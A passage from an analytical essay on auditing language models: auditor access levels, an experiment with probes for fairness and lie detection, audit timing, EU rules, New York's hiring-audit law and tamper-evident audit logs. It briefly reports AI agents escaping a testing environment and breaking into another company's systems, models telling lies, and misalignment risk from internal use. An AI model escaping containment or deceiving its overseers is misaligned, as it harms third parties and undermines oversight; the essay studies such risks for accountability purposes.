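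Providers worry that parameters will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any process on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. This addresses much of the worry about theft, though an auditor could still learn trade secrets.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which doesn't expose the provider's code or data. Black-box tests are cheap enough to repeat often, and the same test works on differently built systems and after a provider changes its training method. The evidence is also easy to attribute, because an output definitely came from the system, while the meaning of a pattern in the parameters is open to dispute.

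The paper treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that a system treats two groups equally, and chooses how often she is willing to reject it wrongly. She can then work out what evidence she needs. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption.

The two papers disagree mainly about how much access auditors should have by default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, but holds that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the audit needs to be rigorous.

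In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the dispute experimentally. They simulated an auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that they trained to do an audit task, and varied its size, its number of queries and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's probabilities or raw score, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

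| Audit task | Models audited | Gain from access | Gain from data | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with probes of moderate size or larger | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
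| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.13 from the last hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one | 0.17 without hidden layers, about 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with the most data |

For the two detection tasks, the gains are increases in AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

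The fairness result favours black-box auditors because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, so she does better to ask for more queries. By contrast, a probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing at detecting a swapped answer, regardless of its size or number of queries.

Lie detection falls in between. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. So a provider could give auditors most of the benefit by showing them one layer. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

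Goyal and colleagues trained the probes behind these numbers on lies that the models were instructed to tell. When they tested the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More data often made the drop worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. This is another problem of construct validity, because a detector with a nearly perfect score may have learned something narrower than lying.

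The experiment also doesn't include fine-tuning or using the parameters to search for harmful inputs, which are among the strongest reasons Casper and colleagues give for deeper access. Two of its three tasks used small classifiers trained on synthetic data. So the experiment doesn't refute their case, but it counts against setting one access level for every model audit. Even the 2023 tools require different levels of access. An auditor can run TruthfulQA with black-box access, while measuring exposure requires the model and its training data.

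In practice, investigators may get less access than any of these proposals recommend. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

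### Is "before release" the right time?

The agents in that case caused damage from a testing environment. Mökander and colleagues place the model audit after pre-training and before release, which made sense when a provider pre-trained a model, released it and left most of the adapting to others. They already knew that some developers trained models further on human ratings of their answers. Such training is now a large part of a model's development and changes what the model can do and refuses to do.

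The auditor therefore has to choose when to test the model. Testing straight after pre-training leaves plenty of time for changes, but hardly anyone will use that version. Testing the finished model shows what customers will get, but the provider then has less time to act on the results and more reason not to delay the release.

Providers also use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. For some kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. An audit just before release would come too late to address the risk from internal use.

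A better schedule would include checks before internal use, before release, and after large updates. This would cost more, and auditors would need access to models that a provider may want to keep secret. But it fits the reasoning behind the 2023 scheme, which is to audit early so that problems are found before they can do harm. In 2024, Mökander and colleagues warned that fixed procedures would become obsolete as systems became more autonomous.

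### Do companies act on the findings?

A model audit is supposed to lead to a better model, and there is now some evidence about whether outside testing has that effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of them as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%).

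The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the share of findings they ignored may be lower than 86%, but outsiders cannot check. The Belfer Center found some uptake in government policy for just 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

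Readers often can't judge the evaluations either. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, and only three gave any information about how the company selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None specified which changes to the model would make the results out of date. A report of "no dangerous behaviour found" means little without details of the testers' access and time, because testers who have the model's parameters for two months are more likely to find such behaviour than testers who have a chat window for two days.

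Staufer and colleagues checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight called for evaluation reports to disclose matters such as how evaluators were chosen and paid, and only two called for details of access and resources. One of those two was the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its code of practice.

### The European rules on general-purpose models

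In 2023, Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft AI Act lacked governance and model audits. The European Commission was then considering whether to class large language models as high-risk systems, a classification that would have involved independent assessors.

The final Act of 2024 instead created a separate category for general-purpose models, with requirements that serve much of the purpose of a model audit. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model and tell developers who build on it about its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models, those classified under the Act as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find.

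But the Act lets the provider do the evaluating. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess conformity under the Act, deal only with high-risk systems. It describes an internal audit function as relevant to general-purpose systems too, but Mökander and colleagues had argued that internal auditing isn't enough by itself.

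The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The law now requires testing for the most powerful models, so the 2023 complaint is out of date on that point. It still holds for independent audits, because the code is voluntary.

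## Application audits and how the three layers feed each other

In Mökander and colleagues' approach, the application audit examines what a finished product does to people, which governance and model audits do not. It combines a functionality audit and an impact audit.

### What the product is for

The first of the functionality auditor's two checks is whether the product's purpose is itself lawful and ethical, judged by the laws, sector guidelines and codes of conduct that apply to it. If it isn't, the product should stay off the market, however well its model performs.

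The auditor also checks whether the application's purpose fits the intended use of the underlying model and allows for the model's known limitations. Suppose a developer sells a symptom checker as a diagnostic tool, although the provider's licence rules out diagnosis. The auditor can catch this only if she has the provider's list of permitted uses, which comes from the governance audit. She also needs the list of limitations from the model audit to tell whether the developer is promising more than the model can do.

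### What the product does to people

The impact auditor looks only at a product's effects, not its purpose or design. Part of this work comes before launch, when developers and regulators can test the product for biases in a sandbox, a controlled setting that imitates the real one. A sandbox can't reproduce everything, so Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to use ethical foresight analysis, which means reasoning about the effects a product could plausibly have.

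Applications still need monitoring after launch. A reviewer can periodically compare samples of the output with a standard, or a program can check outputs continuously and raise an alarm or step in when they leave a set range. Choosing the range takes judgement, because a small employer's monthly hiring figures will cross a narrow limit by chance, while a wide limit lets real problems through.

The auditor mainly checks that the tests before launch followed good practice, that a monitoring plan exists, and that the company has procedures for dealing with failures. She doesn't necessarily do the monitoring herself, so she could approve a sensible plan that later misses a harm.

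Indirect effects are even harder to assess. Mökander and colleagues note in their 2024 restatement that researchers have struggled to determine whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause political polarisation. An auditor with a few months to study one product is unlikely to do better on a similar question.

### Why discrimination and toxic language belong here

A model auditor can measure how often a model produces stereotypes or abusive language, and benchmarks for this existed in 2023. But the same sentence can be abuse in a customer-service chat and an accurate quotation in a tool that sorts complaints about hate speech. Cultural and political groups also disagree about what is toxic, and training a model to avoid toxic language can suppress text written by or about marginalised people. An application auditor knows who uses the product and for what, and can interview those users.

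The same goes for discrimination, since an auditor knows which decision is at stake and which law applies only once there is a product.

### Access, selection and publication

Mökander and colleagues think black-box access is usually enough for application audits, because the auditor studies how outputs depend on inputs. They add that the auditor sometimes needs the input data too.

This seems too optimistic about monitoring. An auditor who sends her own queries learns how a product answers her, but not what it has told other users. She needs the output logs for that, and the developer or the business using the product holds them. Casper and colleagues' case against black-box testing was about behaviour hidden inside a model, but these logs are outside the model, so access to its parameters wouldn't provide them.

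Application audits would be selective, but Mökander and colleagues give no rule for choosing products. The stakes are an obvious guide, since a hiring tool needs an audit more than a spell-checker does. Mökander and colleagues want the results made public, at least in summary, and favour registries, which would help regulators and put pressure on companies to correct their behaviour. These audits differ from certification, which also needs institutions that protect the integrity of the process, so "audited" does not mean "approved".

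### What passes between the layers

The three audits give effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them, according to Mökander and colleagues. A diagram in the 2024 restatement lists what each audit supplies to the others. These are the main items:

| From | To | What passes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Model audit | Training datasets, access to the model, testing procedures | Testing the model properly |
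| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses | Judging whether a product's purpose fits the model |
| Model audit | Application audit | The model's characteristics and limitations | Judging whether the developer allowed for them |
| Application audit | Model audit | Output logs | Redesigning the model and updating its documentation |
| Application audit | Governance audit | Impact reports, analysis of failures | Checking that the provider learns from its customers' problems |

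The governance auditor has to check that the provider's development process includes a way to use this feedback. Otherwise the provider could receive the logs and not act on them. Because a documented process may not be followed, she would do better to pick a few past reports and find out what the provider did about each.

The provider also has to obtain the logs. They may contain personal data, and a downstream developer may not want to reveal how its product fails. The provider could make reporting a condition of access to the model, but it would then have to persuade customers to agree.

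### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a downstream developer builds a CV-screening tool on a provider's model, and an employer uses the tool to decide whom to interview.

Before launch, the governance auditor recorded that the provider's licence allows CV screening only if a person reviews every rejection, and that a named manager at the provider handles reports of harm. The model auditor recorded that the model tends to rate a CV lower if it shows a career break. The functionality auditor confirmed that the tool's purpose was lawful and allowed by the licence, and noted that the developer had instructed the model to ignore career breaks. The impact auditor tested the tool on old applications, found no large gap between groups, and had the developer set an alarm.

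The tool then selects 120 of 400 applicants in one group (30%) and 66 of 300 in another (22%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.73, which is below the developer's threshold of 0.8, so the alarm goes off. That threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, under which US agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, the rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the federal agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

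Six more selections from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Still, if group made no difference to selection, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. The auditor has good reason to investigate, but the applicants' qualifications might explain the difference.

She searches the output logs for rejected CVs that show career breaks, removes the breaks and runs the CVs again. If many now pass, and the second group had more career breaks, the developer's instruction evidently didn't work. The developer then has to redesign the tool, and the employer should look again at the rejected applicants.

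At the model level, the documentation should now warn that telling the model to ignore career breaks is not a reliable fix. The next model audit should include pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they show a career break, and the provider may decide to retrain the model. At the provider, the governance auditor checks that the report reached the named manager, that she recorded a decision and her reasons, and that the provider warned other developers whose products screen CVs. The best reason to link the layers is that this warning can help applicants whose CVs are screened by tools that nobody has audited.

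If the auditor instead found that the developer had told the model to favour "continuous experience", the developer would be at fault and the provider might have nothing to change. The selection rates are the same in both cases, but the earlier records help the auditor work out which company has to act.

### How application audits have fared in New York

Mökander and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of mandatory AI auditing. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

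This is an impact audit with a narrow measure. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. For tools that score applicants, she compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish excellent ratios while interviewing almost no one from one group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave open whether she should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

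Few audits have been published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

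These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an employer without a report may be violating the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may not use such a tool at all. "Null compliance" refers to this uncertainty. A regulator would have to investigate each company to resolve it.

*Null Compliance* collected 13 distinct published reports, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, they found that many tools could fall below this threshold. Suppose a tool selects 30% of one group and 75 of 300 people (25%) in another, for a ratio of 0.83. If it also rejected 50 people of unknown group, and all of them belonged to the second group, that group's true rate would be 75 of 350, or 21%, and the ratio would be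 0.71.

Gerchick and colleagues also spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, because they knew of no public register kept by the city. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit over last year's at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved. These problems support the 2023 paper's recommendation of registries, because publishing audits does little good if nobody can find or compare the results.

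The latest official review, the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place. The auditors made 12 test calls, and the city received only two complaints in two years, according to an IT firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

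The small number of complaints is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Few employers had posted the notices, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them it screened them.

Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) says the department has more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, takes a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general.

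New York's law is only a partial test of the three-layered approach, because it covers many tools that don't run on language models and requires no functionality, model or governance audit. But it shows what can go wrong with selective audits when the companies concerned decide what gets audited. It also doesn't require feedback to the provider, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 has met its duty to publish even if the maker of the underlying model never hears about it.

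### Carrying records from one company to another

The links between layers depend on records that several companies hold. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) cites the three-layered approach and proposes a way to keep and connect such records.

Their system is a log kept throughout a model's life. Software adds an entry when somebody trains, tests or releases the model, or changes its settings. People add entries for decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a safety requirement, and give their reasons. Each entry has a time and an identifier for the model, dataset or product concerned, so an auditor can work out which version was running on a given day and who approved it.

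To make tampering visible, the system gives each entry a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash of entry n is

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where eₙ is the content of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the one before, and H is the function that computes the code. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and repairing it means recalculating every hash that follows. An auditor can check the chain by running the calculation again from the start.

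A company may refuse to share its whole log, so Ojewale and colleagues propose *signed pointers*. The company publishes a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details, such as the model version. In the CV example, the developer's log could point to the provider's record of the model test. An auditor could then confirm which test applied to which version without seeing the training data.

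A company that controls the entire log could defeat the hash chain by rewriting an entry and recalculating all the later hashes, so signatures or an outside timestamping service would make the evidence much stronger. The log also can't show an event that nobody recorded. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so the auditor in the CV example would still need to rerun the CVs.

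They have built a small open-source library that records training, model use and human approvals, and checks the hash chain. The library is a proof of concept, and they leave it to future research to study how developers and auditors would use it. It makes the record-keeping look feasible, but companies would still need a reason to connect their logs.

### Do three layers cover enough?

The scheme leaves out governance audits of downstream developers because there are so many of them, and their number is a problem for application audits too. New York's difficulties involved only one kind of product in one city. Mökander and colleagues suggest that providers could require audits as a condition of using their models. This could work where customers use a model through the provider's own service, because the provider can cut off their access. The requirement is much harder to enforce for models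 that anyone can download.

The scheme also assumes that one company makes the model and another builds the product. Providers now sell applications themselves, including chatbots and coding tools. A provider that does this already has the output logs, which should make feedback easier. But it also writes the list of permitted uses, decides whether its product complies, and holds the evidence of harm. There is no outside developer to complain that the model's documentation is wrong, so independent auditors matter more.

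In other cases, more companies are involved than the scheme has layers. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, distinguish the provider, the firm that builds a product on the model, and the organisation that uses the product. In the CV example, the employer might choose how many people to interview and whether anyone really reviews the rejections. Local Law 144 puts the duty on the employer, but the three-layered approach has no governance audit for employers. An application auditor could examine how the employer uses the tool, but would need both the employer and the developer to cooperate.

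The 2024 warning about fixed procedures and growing autonomy applies to all three audits. Mökander and colleagues reason that it is hard to predict how a highly autonomous system will fail in a changing environment, or even to specify what it should do there. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that ordinary systems change too. Providers update models and safety filters after release, and businesses change the documents a model draws on, so the system an inspector sees may not be the one running a week later.

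Continuous monitoring suits CV screening, where an auditor can track a rate across hundreds of similar decisions. It suits AI agents less well, because an agent can delete a company's records in one step, and an alarm afterwards comes too late. Auditors would also have to examine what an agent has permission to do. Even this would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because there was no product to audit.

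A more basic problem is the claim that the three audits are "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks of language models. In their appendix, Mökander and colleagues extend this to "the full range of risks", which includes the loss of work to automation, a risk they concede the scheme doesn't capture. None of the three audits includes a step for measuring job losses across an economy, so it's hard to reconcile the two statements by saying that audits can identify job losses but can't prevent them.

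Some harms could also build up across products. Suppose 50 employers use different screening tools that all run on the same model, and each tool has an acceptable impact ratio. The model might still reject the same few people every time, so that they can't find work anywhere. Each application auditor would see only one of a person's rejections, and the model auditor would have finished before any of the tools existed. To find the pattern, someone would have to combine logs from many products, which the scheme allows but doesn't make anyone's job. "Jointly sufficient" is therefore too strong, though three linked audits could still find many problems that separate audits would miss.

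There is little practical evidence on that last point. A search of research preprints found no case in which auditors had run governance, model and application audits as one coordinated process. The search did not cover news reports or company announcements, so it may have missed a case that researchers haven't written up. The nearest match was *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out one auditor's criteria for Local Law 144. The criteria include governance and risk assessment as well as the required comparison of groups, because numbers alone can miss much of the harm that biased systems do. This combines governance and application audits for a single kind of product, without a separate audit of the underlying model. Evidence is also limited for other accountability methods. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers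 had argued for most of the mechanisms without measuring whether they worked.
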